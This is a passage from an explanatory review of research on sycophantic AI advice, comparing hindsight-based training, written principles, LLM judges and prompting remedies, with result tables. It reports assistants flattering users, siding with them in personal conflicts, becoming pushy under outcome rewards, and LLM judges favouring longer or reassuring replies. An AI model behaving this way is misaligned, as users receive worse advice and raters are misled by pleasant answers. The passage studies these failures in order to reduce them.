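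They then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. A purchase that did not meet the buyer's needs scored −1 for benefit, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored more the closer its price was to the lowest available.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
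|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can matter, at least when a product either has a feature or does not. The effect was much smaller on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before any of this training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.667 after hindsight training.

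Personal advice is harder because the simulator must predict how a particular partner will react to a confession. If it wrongly predicts that every apology will succeed, the assistant will learn to recommend apologies even when they are dangerous. The method also measures only the user's benefit, so secrecy may count as a success if the partner never finds out about the messages. A developer who wants accountable advice would have to include the partner's interests too.

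Real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but collecting them takes time, and exposing people to bad advice to record the results raises ethical problems. Rewarding outcomes can also make an adviser pushy, as it did when Williams and colleagues simulated undecided users.

### Written principles and the judges that apply them

Companies can also define good advice in advance in documents such as Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec. A written principle can require an assistant to mention the partner's interests even if most users would rather it did not. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports training on explicit rules or supervision by other models.

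But a principle affects training only when a person or, often, an LLM judge turns it into examples or scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that principles for AI models have tended to put safety guardrails first and have not been enough to stop models from siding with users in personal conflicts. To measure the effect of a document of principles, a developer would have to compare models trained with and without it.

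LLM judges can bring back the bias that the principles were meant to remove, as happened with the rubrics for pleasant qualities in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. The misleading immediate ratings that Liang and colleagues used in training also came from a language model, so replacing human raters did not prevent the problem.

Judges make simpler mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues had to adjust GPT-4's verdicts because it favours longer replies. When Papadatos and Freedman asked GPT-4 which of two comments on a poem was more positive, it changed its answer in 17.5% of cases after they swapped the order, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging removes a preference for whichever reply comes first, but not a preference for reassurance, which is the same in either order. A developer needs pairs in which the more reassuring reply gives worse advice,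 and people who can explain why it is worse, to find that second preference.

When answers can be checked, developers can reward correctness directly. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning made its answers to misleading prompts much more truthful, while telling models to reason step by step often made their answers worse. Such training could help with the factual parts of advice, but not with the moral parts.

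### Advice that is too cold or too critical

Some remedies would remove sympathy along with flattery. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty that begins when the emotional tone of a reply resembles the user's too closely:

corrected reward = helpfulness reward − 0.1 · max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A similarity of 0.8 would subtract 0.05 points, though the settings are suggestions. The penalty is meant to discourage the assistant from mirroring the user's emotions without making it hostile. But it acts on tone, when the more serious fault may be in the substance. A sad, gentle reply to a bereaved person could lose points, while a calm reply telling the user that reading the messages was perfectly reasonable could lose none.

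Pulipaka and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off with a prompt designed to make models both firm and warm. It cut sycophancy failures by roughly half or more in all four models, for example from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra. Their purely factual prompt lowered the rate by a further 5 to 18 percentage points but made replies colder. Both prompts changed the behavior of models that were already trained, so the results don't show that training with a reward could produce the same balance.

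An adviser can also blame people who did nothing wrong. On Reddit posts, PlurPO made this mistake more often than the methods it was compared with, though not when it judged both sides of the same quarrel. How much this matters depends on how many of the people asking for advice are at fault. Suppose 20 of every 100 users who ask about a conflict are. Cutting the share of them who are wrongly cleared from 75% to 34%, as PlurPO did, would correct about eight verdicts. But if the share of blameless users who are wrongly blamed rose by ten percentage points, eight more of the other 80 would get a wrong verdict, which would offset the gain.
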